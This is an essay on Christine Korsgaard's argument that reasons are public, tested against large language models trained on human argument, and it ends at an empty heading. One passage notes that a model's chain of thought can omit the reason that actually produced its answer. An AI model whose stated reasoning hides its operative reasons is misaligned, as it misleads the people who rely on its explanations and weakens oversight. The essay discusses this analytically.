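# The publicity of reasons and language models trained on human argument

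## What public reasons are, and what a language model is trained on

A reason for action is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. The best-known defence of the thesis that reasons are public comes from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She holds that one person's reasons can have normative force for others, meaning that they can bear on what others ought to do. She models this view on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only its speaker could understand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a test case for the thesis. Developers train them on a vast amount of writing in which people justify, excuse, advise and object, and the finished systems can produce reasons on almost any subject within seconds. It is hard to discuss whether such a system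 takes part in giving reasons without first defining "reason", "public" and "taking part".

### Normative, operative and stated reasons

Suppose a woman turns down a colleague's dinner invitation, telling him that she has a train to catch at six the next morning. She does have a train to catch, but she declined because he told sailing stories for two hours last time. If he had been better company, she would have gone despite the train. The early train is a *normative reason* for her to decline, meaning that it counts in favour of declining. It is also her *stated reason*, the one she offers when she explains herself. The sailing stories are her *operative reason*, the consideration that in fact moved her. Her stated reason is true and would have justified declining, but it doesn't tell him why she declined.

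Philosophers more often use the term "motivating reasons" for operative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours it, but ministers may introduce it partly because some of them own shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks. The entry also reports Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people use one notion of a reason to answer two questions, and that there are not two sorts of reason. The questions are whether there is a good reason to do something and why someone did it, and sometimes a single fact answers both.

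The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the reasons that motivate an action from the reasons that explain it, a distinction that matters more for machines than for people. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so he has no normative reason to kill her. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Applied to a language model, "operative reason" means the consideration that in fact produced the answer, whether or not the system took that consideration to favour anything.

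Normative reasons also vary in weight. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone at the table, that is a reason to keep quiet. Both are reasons, even though one outweighs the other.

### Three senses of "public"

Ruth and Paul are strangers sharing a compartment on a night train. They have equally bad headaches, and the first-aid box has one tablet left. Ruth says, "I want the last tablet, and so do you."

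Paul knows what a headache is and what the tablet does, and he can see why someone in her state would take it. Her reason is public in the sense that *others can understand it*. Nearly every reason that people have stated is public in this sense, including the bad ones, and even a committed egoist can accept this.

Ruth must also concede that if her headache gives her a reason to take the tablet, Paul's headache gives him one, since the only difference she can point to is that hers is hers. This is *universality*, the principle that if a consideration is a reason for me, a like consideration is a reason for anyone in my position. Several philosophers have tried to derive morality from it. But Ruth has conceded only that Paul has a reason to take the tablet, not that his headache gives *her* any reason to let him. She can sincerely grant him his reason while taking the tablet herself. Korsgaard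 accepts this criticism of arguments from consistency. She writes that consistency can make me agree that your desires are reasons for you exactly as mine are for me, and that our reasons could still "leave us eternally at odds".

What she wants is *shared force*. On this view Ruth's headache counts, for Paul, in favour of leaving her the tablet, and his counts for her. It is this thesis that goes by the name of the publicity of reasons, and its opposite is the view that all reasons are private, so that each has force only for the person who has it. An earlier essay, Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, puts the contrast in terms of ownership. Reasons may be alike for everyone and yet be "personal property", or they may be "common property". She borrows a test from Thomas Nagel, the philosopher whose work the essay discusses, and the test fits the train compartment well. Compare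 two principles:

- There is a reason for any agent to relieve *her own* headache.
- There is a reason for any agent to relieve *any person's* headache.

Both principles are fully general. But in the principle about one's own headache, the words "her own" refer to whoever is acting, so it directs Ruth to relieve her headache and Paul to relieve his. Under the principle about any person's headache, Ruth and Paul must each consider both headaches.

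A reason that people share need not be equally strong for all of them. If my life's ambition is to climb Kilimanjaro, strangers do not have as strong a reason as I do to get me up the mountain. Nagel once held that my reason to do something gives everyone an equally strong reason to bring it about that I do it, but he later gave up that view. Ayars (2024), in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, works with the more modest claim that if something is a reason for a person to act, it is a reason for anyone else not to interfere. She applies it to two shipwrecked people fighting over the last plank, where each has at least some reason to give way because the other needs it. The tablet case is similar, with lower stakes. Paul has some reason not to snatch the tablet, but his own headache may outweigh it, so the fact that reasons are shared does not by itself decide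 who gets the tablet. It also makes the thesis hard to test because, as Ayars notes, a very weak or outweighed reason is hard to tell from no reason at all. If Paul swallows the tablet without a qualm, that does not show whether the egoist or Korsgaard is right.

Shared force also doesn't require values to exist independently of the people who have them. Korsgaard distinguishes two ways Ruth's relief might matter to everyone. On Objective Realism, her relief is good in itself, and that value is there for all of us. On Intersubjectivism, it is good for everyone *because* it is good for Ruth, so the value wouldn't exist in a world without anyone like her. Korsgaard sympathizes with Intersubjectivism, on which reasons belong to the relations between people.

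The publicity of reasons is different from the political doctrine of "public reason", which John Rawls made prominent. That doctrine holds that the rules of political life should be acceptable to everyone who must live under them.

### The diary and the rule

Korsgaard hopes to show that reasons have shared force by treating them as Wittgenstein treated meanings. Wittgenstein used the example of a diary in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

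Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man has no other way of saying what S is. He cannot call it an itch, because other people know what itches are, and he cannot link it to rises in his blood pressure, because then anyone with a gauge could check the diary. He can only concentrate on the sensation and tell himself that this is what "S" means. When he later writes "S" again, his only ground for thinking the entry correct is that the feeling strikes him as S. If a different sensation had struck him that way, he would have written the same letter, and nothing would have marked it as a mistake. In a remark that Korsgaard quotes, Wittgenstein says that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and he concludes that we cannot talk about "right" here at all.

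On one reading, the diarist's problem is that there is no standard for whether he has remembered correctly. Some commentators take the problem to be bad memory, but people also forget facts about public objects. Two friends who name a tree "T" and forget which tree it was can still work it out, for example because T was the only oak in the wood. The diarist has nothing like this to check his memory against. Wittgenstein compares consulting the impression a second time to buying another copy of the morning paper to make sure that the first was true.

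The argument is only against a private language, meaning one that nobody else could understand even in principle. It doesn't rule out a code that one person invents and never shares, or a dying language with one speaker left, because somebody else could learn either of them. Korsgaard says explicitly that I may have a personal language, so long as I could bind another person to its meanings in the way I bind myself.

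The diary example is part of a broader puzzle about what it is to follow a rule, which Saul Kripke put in its most famous form in 1982. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant a different operation, "quus", which agrees with addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Every sum she has ever done fits both operations. She may reply that she learned a procedure for adding, but the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the words of the procedure. Kripke concluded that no fact about her, taken alone, makes 125 the correct answer; we count her as following the rule because her answers agree with what other users of the word expect. On this community reading, no one can be right or wrong without other people. Many scholars deny that Wittgenstein held any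 such view, and Kripke himself presented it only as the argument had struck him. John McDowell, for one, thinks the puzzle comes from assuming that we must interpret a rule before we can follow it, whereas people trained in a practice of adding simply add. The disagreement matters for anyone who borrows from Wittgenstein, because requiring a standard that others *could* apply is much weaker than requiring a community that actually applies it.

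### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or more, called parameters. Its input is a stretch of text, cut into words and pieces of words known as tokens. Its output is a probability for every token that might come next. In *pretraining*, developers feed it a vast corpus, largely of human writing (web pages, books, articles, forum threads, program code), and at each point they compare the probabilities with the token that actually followed. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token:

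penalty = −log *p*(next token | text so far)

If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms); if it gives the token a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Given the sentence "Ruth had already taken the full dose that evening, so she let Paul have the last ...", a model that has learned something about how people connect doses, headaches and decisions will put more probability on "tablet" than one that has only counted which words are common. Prediction can therefore teach a system a good deal about reasons. But the penalty measures only how well the model's predictions fit the text. The corpus contains both careful court judgments and sales patter, and a model lowers its penalty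 by predicting either one well.

Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. *Post-training* turns it into a model that answers. Developers train it on sample conversations of the kind they want. They also have people or other models compare its responses, then adjust its parameters to make the preferred ones more likely. Where software can check the result, as with much mathematics and programming, they reinforce correct attempts. Post-training affects which reasons a user reads and in what tone, so a chatbot's justification reflects both what people wrote and what the developer chose to reinforce.

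Many current models also write out a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can affect the answer, much as notes on paper help with long division. It can also omit the reason that decided the answer, as the dinner guest did when she talked about trains. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match its operative ones. A chain of thought counts as stated reasons until experiments show how much it affected the answer.

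### What "taking part" may mean

Ruth and Paul ask the chatbot on Paul's phone which of them should have the tablet. It replies that Paul should, because Ruth has mentioned that she takes a blood thinner and the tablet is aspirin, which would add to her risk of bleeding. Someone who says the chatbot has taken part in their exchange of reasons may be making any of four claims.

The least demanding claim is that the model *supplies arguments others can use*. Ruth and Paul can understand this argument, check it against the packet and act on it. A printed leaflet in the first-aid box would have done the same for them without deliberating.

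A leaflet cannot respond, however, when Ruth looks again and finds that the tablet is paracetamol. The reason for giving it to Paul no longer holds, so the advice should change. If she had said instead that the train was running late, the advice should stay the same. Saying that a model *tracks which claims support or exclude which* means that its answers change with the considerations that matter and not with others. Wilfrid Sellars called the network of these relations between claims the space of reasons. One apt reply is weak evidence of tracking, since the corpus may contain something very similar, so a tester would have to vary the case many times. Tracking also comes in degrees. A program that checks mathematical proofs tracks entailment almost perfectly, but only within a very narrow domain.

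Nobody reproaches a proof checker, though. Reproach involves a separate claim, that the model can be held to what it says. Suppose the packet said "paracetamol" all along and Paul had typed in the label. Ruth complains, and the chatbot writes an apology and a new verdict. Perhaps it has withdrawn something it was bound to defend, a commitment in Robert Brandom's sense. Or perhaps it has produced the text that usually follows a complaint, and the company that sells the service answers for the mistake. The chatbot's words are the same in both cases, so whether it is answerable must depend on something else.

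Finally, someone may mean that the model *has reasons of its own*, so that something counts, for the model, in favour of its doing one thing rather than another, as Ruth's headache counts in favour of her taking the tablet. This claim could be false even if the other three were true. A press officer can argue well, keep his story consistent and answer for every word of it, even though the reasons he gives are entirely his employer's. An operative reason would not be enough either, because something always produces the output. What would be enough is disputed even for animals. In a passage that Korsgaard quotes, Nagel says that if cockroaches cannot think about what they should do, there is nothing they should do, but elsewhere in the same book he calls suffering bad, period. Korsgaard finds the two remarks hard to reconcile. If the model did have reasons of its own, universality would require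 Ruth and Paul only to admit that it had them, whereas on Korsgaard's thesis those reasons would also have some force for Ruth and Paul.

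## Korsgaard's argument that reasons cannot be private

Ruth wants the last tablet. She can admit that Paul's headache gives him a reason to take it and still deny that it gives her any reason to leave it for him. Korsgaard wants to show that this position is untenable, but she agrees that it is consistent, so she needs an argument that doesn't accuse Ruth of inconsistency. She first gave one in the Tanner Lectures at Cambridge in November 1992, where it takes up about eight printed pages, and revised it for her 1996 book. She moves quickly, relies heavily on examples and does not number her premises, so readers have to supply some of the links between steps themselves.

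### Why consistency is not enough

Before she turns to other people, Korsgaard takes herself to have established two things about a person considered alone. The first is that reflection has authority over us. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. A woman who wants to cancel a dental appointment can ask whether wanting to is any reason to do it, and it then seems to her as if something over and above her desires were choosing between them. Korsgaard calls the part that asks and decides the thinking self, and the part that carries out the decision, or fails to, the acting self. The acting self often disobeys, but people who act against their own verdict feel guilt or regret, and Korsgaard takes this to mean that the acting self still concedes the thinking self's right to govern. She borrows from Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moral philosopher,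 the distinction between this authority and irresistible power, which reflection lacks.

Korsgaard also argues that to have reasons at all, a person needs some conception of who she is (a mother, a Catholic, a doctor) under which she finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. She needs this conception because she is human, so by relying on it she already treats her own humanity as something that matters.

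In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth made an elaborate attempt to get from here to morality by consistency. Beyleveld sets out the steps in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*. Albert acts for some purpose. Whatever it is, he needs certain things to act with any success, such as life, health and freedom of action, so he must think that he ought to defend his having them. Brenda could take them away, so he must also think that she ought not to, which amounts to claiming a right against her. His ground for the claim is simply that he is an agent. Brenda is an agent too, so he must grant her the same right.

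Bernard Williams, criticising an argument that he had modelled on this one, accepted the final step. If being an agent is enough to give Albert a right, it is enough to give Brenda one. He thought that the mistake came earlier, when Albert first claims the right. Albert's need for freedom gives Albert a reason to resist interference, but it doesn't follow that it gives Brenda a reason not to interfere. Korsgaard makes much the same complaint about Gewirth and about Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism*: both, in her view, start from reasons that are private and try to reach reasons that are not. (Beyleveld, who defends Gewirth, denies that Gewirth assumes anything of the kind.)

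She also objects that even if the argument from consistency worked, it could show at most that I have an obligation to myself to treat you well. Suppose I have resolved, as a matter of self-respect, never to break a window, and then I break yours. I have let myself down, and you are involved only as the window's owner. In the 1996 version, as Beyleveld quotes it, she says that I would have duties "about you" but that this would not show that there are things "that I owe to you".

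So Korsgaard needs to show how you can obligate me directly. She reasons that I can obligate myself because I am conscious of myself, so for you to obligate me, I must be conscious of you, and you must be able to "get under my skin". De Maagt classes her argument as one from the second-person perspective, which starts from what people do when they interact and asks what makes it possible. Gewirth's argument starts instead from what a single agent must accept. The label fits only the second half of Korsgaard's argument, because her opening premises could all be true of someone who had never met anyone.

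According to Korsgaard, people think practical reasons are private because they think reflection is private, and they think reflection is private because they think consciousness is. In *The origin of value and the scope of obligation*, the chapter of the 1996 book that contains the argument, she traces the egoist's objection to a false view of reasons as "private mental entities", and she draws on Wittgenstein to argue against that view.

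### The premises

Put as a list, the argument runs as follows:

1. A claim about meaning is a claim about how people ought to take a word: if X means Y, one ought to take X for Y.
2. An "ought" of this kind requires two parties, a legislator who lays it down and a citizen who is able to disobey it.
3. If only the speaker could ever identify what a word refers to, she could not misuse the word. So no word can have a meaning that is incommunicable in principle.
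4. A claim about a reason is likewise a claim about what someone should do: if R is a reason to do A, one should do A because of R. This too requires a legislator and a citizen who is able to disobey.
5. When someone deliberates alone, her thinking self is the legislator and her acting self is the citizen.
6. However she binds herself, it must be possible for her to bind another person in exactly the same way.
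7. People do bind one another in this way when they talk.
8. So reasons are not private. One person's reasons can have normative force for another.
9. Anyone who takes her own humanity to be a law to others must therefore take their humanity to be a law to her.

The last step yields moral obligations. Korsgaard says in the book that this step will be "easy" once she has established that reasons are public, so her argument depends almost entirely on the earlier steps.

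### Why it takes two to make a meaning

For Korsgaard, the relation between a word and its meaning is like that between a recipe and a cook, because it allows for mistakes. A cook who adds sugar when the recipe calls for salt has made a mistake, and someone who hears "salt" and fetches sugar has misunderstood. A purely causal relation doesn't allow for this. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg jerks, the leg can't get it wrong. Korsgaard therefore describes meaning in legal terms, in which one party lays down that people are to take the word for the thing, and another ought to comply but may not.

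Korsgaard uses this to explain the mistake of Wittgenstein's diarist, who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation that he can identify in no other way. He has tried to make it a law that "S" stands for that sensation and no other. But he can identify the sensation only as the one that makes him feel like writing "S", so he complies whenever he feels like writing it. Since he cannot break the law, he has not made one. Korsgaard offers this as one way to understand the private language argument. It requires less than the community reading that Kripke made famous, because the diarist doesn't need neighbours who agree with him, only a citizen who could get it wrong.

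Korsgaard argues that Hobbes and Hume, like the diarist, described a standard that nobody could fail to meet. Hobbes, she says, held that a law binds only those whom the sovereign has the power to punish. But a thief who escapes punishment has shown that the sovereign lacked that power over him, so on this account he did nothing wrong. Hume, as she reads him, identified your reason with your strongest desire. If you always act on your strongest desire, you can never act against reason.

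### Legislator and citizen in one person

Reasons have the same structure, on Korsgaard's view. Suppose Marta has to drive at six tomorrow morning and decides before dinner that this is a reason not to drink. When she is offered a drink at dinner, she can keep to her decision or accept. If she accepts, she has gone wrong by her own standard. Her thinking self laid down a law and her acting self broke it, so both of the parties that a reason requires are present without anyone else being involved.

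In a footnote, Korsgaard addresses a possible disanalogy between reasons and meanings. The diarist cannot mean a sensation by "S" just now and never again, because then he could not be wrong, but Marta's thinking self might seem able to bind her acting self for a single moment. Korsgaard thinks it cannot, because we cannot coherently think of an acting self as existing only at that moment. If she is right, a reason, like a meaning, has to apply beyond the moment in which someone adopts it.

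An egoist can accept the argument so far. He too has a thinking self and an acting self, and if he decides to save for his retirement and then loses the money in a casino, he has disobeyed his own law. Earlier in the same lecture, Korsgaard allows that someone might think of herself as the steward of her own interests and so live by the egoist's law. As long as one person can fill both roles, the claim that it takes two to make a reason isn't about other people.

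### From one person to two

Korsgaard extends the argument from one person to two in a single sentence about language. She has just explained that I can have a language of my own, in which I make the meanings normative for myself by undertaking to use words in certain ways. She then adds that, whatever method I use to bind myself to those meanings, I must be able to bind somebody else "in exactly the same way". From then on, she treats the claim as true of reasons too.

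Korsgaard's argument that reasons cannot be private rests on her view of what meanings and reasons are. She says that talk about reasons is shorthand for talk about the demands we make on ourselves and each other. She denies that a reason is an object in one person's mind, which no one else could have. A demand has an author and an addressee, and nothing about demands in general requires the addressee to be part of the author's own mind. If Marta's thinking self can address a demand to her acting self, which is free to ignore it, then she can also address one to Jon, who is sitting next to her and is free to ignore it too.

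But what would it be to bind Jon "in exactly the same way"? With words the answer is clear enough. Suppose Marta has invented the word "glim" for wine that has been open too long. If she teaches it to Jon and he applies it to a fresh bottle, he is wrong, by the very standard that would make her wrong. There aren't two standards, one for glim-for-Marta and another for glim-for-Jon. With Marta's reason not to drink, however, there are two things that binding Jon might amount to:

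- If Jon has to drive tomorrow, *Jon's* drive is a reason for him not to drink.
- *Marta's* drive is a reason for Jon not to refill her glass.

If it amounts only to the claim about Jon's own drive, Korsgaard has established only universality, which the egoist grants. She needs to show that Marta's drive counts for Jon, and the comparison with language does not show this by itself. In *Korsgaard's Private-Reasons Argument*, Gert (2012) finds more than one Wittgensteinian argument in the book and thinks that none of them works. Most of Korsgaard's support for shared force comes next, when she turns from what must be possible in principle to what happens when people speak to each other.

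### The yellow spot and the called name

Korsgaard argues that one person can set a standard in another's mind just by speaking. Her example is the command "Picture a yellow spot!" Cooperation doesn't explain why you picture the spot, because you could not help doing so without some active resistance. Cause and effect alone doesn't explain it either, because picturing a pink spot would be a mistake, and causal connections cannot be mistaken. She calls something that compels you but that you can still get wrong an obligation. Philosophers have long worried about how we understand words, but she thinks they have paid too little attention to how hard it is not to understand them. She therefore compares linguistic consciousness to a town square, where you may happen to be alone but anyone who speaks your language can walk in.

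The mistake in this example is about the word "yellow", though. Someone who understands the words but declines to picture anything hasn't made that mistake. The example shows that the meaning of a remark binds the person who hears it. Korsgaard needs another case to show that the remark can also give her a reason to act.

If I call out your name as you are walking along, Korsgaard says, you can walk on, but not just as you did before, because now you will be ignoring and slighting me. Walking on will probably take some effort and a certain sense of rebellion. She argues that you would not have to rebel against me unless I were a law to you, and concludes that by calling your name I have given you a reason to stop.

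Korsgaard's evidence that the call gives people a reason to stop, and doesn't merely startle them, is that those who keep going feel like calling back an excuse, such as "Sorry, I must run, I'm late for an appointment." People feel no need to excuse themselves when they ignore a mere noise. The appointment may well outweigh the call, but Korsgaard claims that the call still counts for something, and that this is the normal condition of human life. We tell strangers the time, open doors for them and hurry to answer telephones without first looking for a reason to take other people's reasons into account. If anything, she says, we seem to need a reason not to take them into account.

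In a footnote, Korsgaard makes the claim more modest. Strictly speaking, the needs and demands of others present us with what Kant calls incentives, which automatically come up for consideration as possible reasons. Our own inclinations have the same status. On her account, a desire becomes a reason only if the person can will the principle of acting on it as a law. So when Ruth says that she wants the last tablet, Paul has to consider her wish for it just as he considers his own, and ask whether each really is a reason. An egoist would already reject this, since he considers other people's wants only if he has some special reason to. But this shows only that Paul must consider Ruth's wish, and Korsgaard still has to show that it has some claim on him.

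### The egoist's reply and the tormentor

Korsgaard gives the egoist's obvious reply, which is that she has only been describing psychology. Human beings are very susceptible to pressure from one another and tend to cave in, the egoist says, but nothing so far shows that they have to treat other people's demands as reasons. People also find it hard not to yawn when someone else yawns, and nobody thinks the other person's yawn is a reason to yawn.

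To answer him, she returns to Nagel's argument, which she had earlier found inadequate when it rested on consistency alone. Suppose we are strangers and you are tormenting me. I call on you to stop, and I ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Korsgaard says that if you consider the question, you realise you would resent it as well as dislike it. People resent only what somebody ought not to have done. So when you imagine your resentment, you suppose that your tormentor would have a reason, and in fact an obligation, to stop. Ayars gives the example of someone standing on your broken toe. Your pain gives you a reason to pull your foot away, and if your resentment is legitimate, the pain also gives him a reason to move his.

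Korsgaard's answer is that your imagined tormentor's obligation would come from your own objection to what he was doing, which means that you take yourself to be a law to him. You suppose that you have this standing as "just a person, just someone", in the words of the lectures, and not because of your surname or your job. But I am also someone, and I am objecting to what you are doing to me, so I am a law to you. In the book Korsgaard changes "just a person" to "just human" and says that the *humanity* of others is a law for you, which ties the case more closely to her earlier conclusion about the value of humanity. The case also meets her complaint about duties that I owe only to myself, because your obligation to stop comes from my objection and doesn't depend on any resolution you have made about the sort of person you want to be.

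You could still resist the argument by granting that it would be terrible if someone did that to you, and then adding, "But then I am me, after all." You would be refusing to see yourself as one person among others who are equally real, and as Nagel observed, the argument fails against someone who refuses. Korsgaard replies that nobody really manages to refuse. For the argument to have no force for you, you would have to hear my words as mere noise, and nobody who knows a language can hear it that way. When you hear them as words, you acknowledge that I am someone, and when you acknowledge that you can hear them, you acknowledge that you are someone too. By listening to the argument at all, you have already admitted what the egoist wanted to withhold. Korsgaard gives the same answer to the charge that she has described only susceptibility to pressure. A stronger-willed person might learn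 not to give in to other people, but he could not learn to hear a language he knows as noise.

Much then depends on what we concede when we recognize a speaker as someone. An interrogator who tortures a prisoner for information hears the answers as speech and knows that a person is giving them, or he wouldn't ask. Korsgaard has to say that he has therefore conceded that the prisoner's objection counts against what he is doing, while the egoist will say he has conceded only that the prisoner can talk. Korsgaard can say that the interrogator carries on despite his concession, since on her view a citizen can disobey a law that binds him.

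### The student at the door

In Korsgaard's last case, which doesn't involve pain, a student comes to a teacher's office and says she needs to talk. The teacher has to finish a letter and then go home, so the teacher asks whether the student could come back at about three the next day. The student agrees.

Korsgaard thinks the natural description is that the teacher and student reason together and reach a single decision that they share. If reasons are private, the two must be doing something odder. Each privately reviews their own reasons, comes to a decision and announces it to the other. The process stops when their announcements happen to coincide and both of them know it.

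She then compares this with an exchange of ideas, which she thinks cannot be described in two such ways. If meanings could not be shared, there would be no point in announcing the results of one's private thinking. If they can be shared, people can think an issue through together, and this is what they do when they talk. She asks why an egoist who grants that people can share meanings will not grant that they can share reasons.

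He may answer that teachers and students are a special case, because their personal relationship includes a tacit agreement to take each other's reasons into account, and strangers have no such agreement. Korsgaard replies that this agreement would explain only why they think the exchange worth having. If it gives each of them only a private reason to consider the other's private reasons, each will still withdraw to deliberate alone and then announce a decision. She also denies that a personal relationship consists of an interest in someone else's interests. She thinks friends and married couples can unite their wills, so that authority over what they do belongs to both of them together. If people in such relationships can reason jointly, joint reasoning is possible, and she sees no grounds for denying that it is what usually happens.

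How much this proves depends on how natural one finds Korsgaard's description. Two diplomats who loathe each other can also agree on a time to meet, and it is fair to say that each withdraws to deliberate and comes back to announce the result. The egoist can easily explain this case. He needs a more complicated explanation than Korsgaard does for the teacher and the student, which counts against his view without refuting it.

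### How much the argument claims

Korsgaard predicts that "the myth of egoism will die with the myth of the privacy of consciousness". She accepts that you don't always know what another person is thinking or feeling, and that you have to go by words, expressions and other evidence, so she isn't claiming that minds are open to inspection. But she adds that you can't look around freely in your own mind either. If you are honest and lucky, you know yourself pretty well, and you know some other people better than the rest. The difference between knowing yourself and knowing others is one of degree, so she doesn't think it separates your relation to yourself from your relations to others.

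Korsgaard denies only that there could be a word or a reason that its owner could not, even in principle, share with anyone else. She accepts that people can keep reasons to themselves, as they can the words of a personal language. A castaway could have excellent reasons to ration his water, since his thinking self can lay down a rule that his acting self is tempted to break. In the book, as Beyleveld quotes it, she says that if reasons are essentially public, any privacy they have must be "incidental or ephemeral". Marta's early start is private in this way until she mentions it to Jon.

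Korsgaard's own formula for the conclusion, which De Maagt quotes from the book, is that to act on a reason is to act on a consideration "whose normative force may be shared with others". Because of the word "may", the formula is true if Jon *could* come to treat Marta's drive as counting for him. But suppose Marta tells him about the drive and he tops up her glass anyway. For her to reproach him for ignoring a reason he had, her drive must already have counted for him, whether or not he chose to treat it that way.

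## Objections to the argument, and Korsgaard's later versions

Most of Korsgaard's critics would say that when Jon tops up Marta's glass despite her early drive, he ignores a reason of hers but none of his own. Lin (2023), in *Korsgaardian Conception of Public Reason*, sorts the objections and finds that the most common and most persistent ones center on an ambiguity in the word "public".

### Shareable reasons and shared reasons

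The claim that reasons are public can mean that other people can understand a person's reasons and judge whether they are good (the *thin thesis*), or that her reasons have force for other people, even those who have never agreed to take them into account (the *strong thesis*).

Korsgaard's comparison with the diarist supports the thin thesis at most. If only Ruth could identify her reason for taking the last tablet, she would have no way of being wrong about it, and it would not be a reason, just as the diarist's "S" is not a word. But Paul can identify her reason, and he can correct her about it by pointing out that the tablet is for travel sickness. His ability to do this does not make her headache count as a reason for him.

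Lin distinguishes several places where an argument can move without justification from a weaker claim to a stronger one. Jon might understand Marta's reason without being able to make it his own. He might be able to make it his own only because he is her friend. Even if anyone could make it their own, it wouldn't follow that everyone must. And perhaps all they would share is the principle that people should stay sober for their own drives, which has no bearing on what Jon should do about Marta's glass.

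The last possibility is especially awkward for Korsgaard. As Gert points out, her initial account seems to make all reasons agent-relative, because it derives them from the identity of the person who has them. Marta has a reason to go to the school play because she is the boy's mother, which Jon is not. Korsgaard then claims that arguments like Wittgenstein's show that reasons are agent-neutral, so they count for everyone. She can say that Jon has a reason not to call a staff meeting that afternoon without saying that he should go to the play. But Jon could fully understand why Marta has a reason to go and still ask why he should consider it when he draws up the timetable.

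Molina (2023), in *Razones públicas y normatividad moral*, argues that potentially shared force is not enough for Korsgaard, because the universal obligations she wants depend on force that people actually share. Molina adds that Korsgaard doesn't use her own account of how reasons get their force to close this gap, and that doing so would damage her case for unconditional respect. It might do so because, on that account, a consideration becomes a reason when someone endorses it on reflection. Marta's drive would then become a reason for Jon only once he endorsed it, and if he never did, he would owe her nothing.

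The comparison with language doesn't solve the problem either. Meanings bind only the people who use the words. A cook who hears "salt" and fetches sugar has made a mistake, but a visitor who speaks only Hungarian and fetches nothing has not. If reasons work the same way, they bind only the people who exchange them, and Korsgaard has to show that everyone does. Her best answer is that people can't help understanding a language they know. But the same difficulty remains, because the interrogator understands his prisoner's pleas without accepting that they oblige him.

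### The Mafioso

In his comments in the 1996 book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He keeps his word to his associates, despises weakness in himself, and would be ashamed to shirk a killing that the code required. If obligations come from the identity under which a person values himself, this man seems to have an obligation to kill. Mark LeBar's 2001 paper, *Korsgaard, Wittgenstein, and the Mafioso*, applies the same example to the appeal to Wittgenstein.

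It is hard to see how the publicity of reasons would reform him. His reasons are already public among his associates, who understand one another, make demands on one another and resent betrayal. Wittgenstein's argument is against a language that only one person could speak, so it does not apply to a code with forty adherents.

Korsgaard replied in the same volume that the Mafioso's obligation is in one sense real, but that he has a deeper obligation to give up the role. If he kept asking why his code matters, he would find that he relies on the value of his own humanity, and the code is incompatible with valuing humanity. This reply depends on his continuing to ask, and Robert Stern, whose work De Maagt discusses, objects that for some people a particular identity is enough to end the questions. On Stern's view, only someone who doubts every role he has must fall back on his humanity, and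 Mafiosi probably don't have such doubts.

### Whether Wittgenstein is any help

Some critics object to Korsgaard's reliance on Wittgenstein. In *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons*, Gert (2015) argues that Wittgenstein's outlook is opposed to her project. First, Korsgaard holds that human action essentially involves being guided by a principle that the agent has in mind, as when Marta adopts the rule of not drinking before a drive. Wittgenstein rejected the idea that people who follow a rule must be guided by anything like a mental representation of it. Second, Korsgaard starts from the first-person perspective, with someone asking herself what to do. Wittgenstein tried to play down that perspective, and stressed the social role of even those concepts that seem to belong to it, such as sensation and intention.

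The natural reply is that Korsgaard can use Wittgenstein's argument without accepting the rest of his philosophy. Gert notes that she now stresses that her argument was only meant to be analogous to the private language argument. She needs only Wittgenstein's point that a standard nobody could fail to meet is not a standard, and she can accept that while rejecting his views on rules and on the first person.

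However, if the private language argument is only an analogy, it can suggest that reasons are public but can't prove it, so Korsgaard must show independently that reasons resemble meanings in the relevant respect. Gert's point about rules makes that harder. If competent speakers mostly use words correctly without consulting any law, Korsgaard's model of legislator and citizen is doubtful for meaning, so it can't support the same model for reasons. Gert's point applies to any human or machine that conforms to a rule without consulting it.

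Beyleveld thinks that Korsgaard's argument needs no outside support. The Wittgensteinian part, he says, shows why Albert must treat Brenda as an agent if she behaves like one. That would answer someone who took Brenda for a waxwork, but the egoist knows that she is a person. And if Korsgaard has already shown that Albert must think of himself as a law to others simply because he is an agent, it follows by logic alone that Brenda is a law to him. Beyleveld says that Korsgaard's own argument presupposes this step. Her case of the tormentor supports him, because in it she reasons from "I am a law to others because I am someone" to "so is he".

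Beyleveld follows Gewirth in arguing that Albert cannot escape the conclusion by claiming his right on some narrower ground, such as his exceptional talent. If Albert had the right only because of his talent, he would lose it along with the talent. But according to Gewirth's argument, he must claim the right for as long as he is an agent, talented or not. If he makes it depend on talent, he contradicts what he has to accept as an agent. So his ground must be agency, which Brenda has too.

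All of this follows if Albert must claim a right, but Williams rejected that step. Beyleveld agrees that Williams refuted the version of the argument that Williams himself constructed. But he thinks that in Gewirth's own version, Albert's commitment to defending his life and freedom does yield a demand on Brenda. The egoist can reply that a goalkeeper ought to stop every shot but does not think that the other side ought to stop shooting. Beyleveld might say that the goalkeeper *chose* to play, whereas nobody can choose not to be an agent. But that shows only that Albert can't give up defending himself, which the egoist never asked him to do. Dropping Wittgenstein saves Korsgaard some trouble, but the disputed step from a reason for Albert to a demand on Brenda then comes earlier in the argument.

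### Acting together

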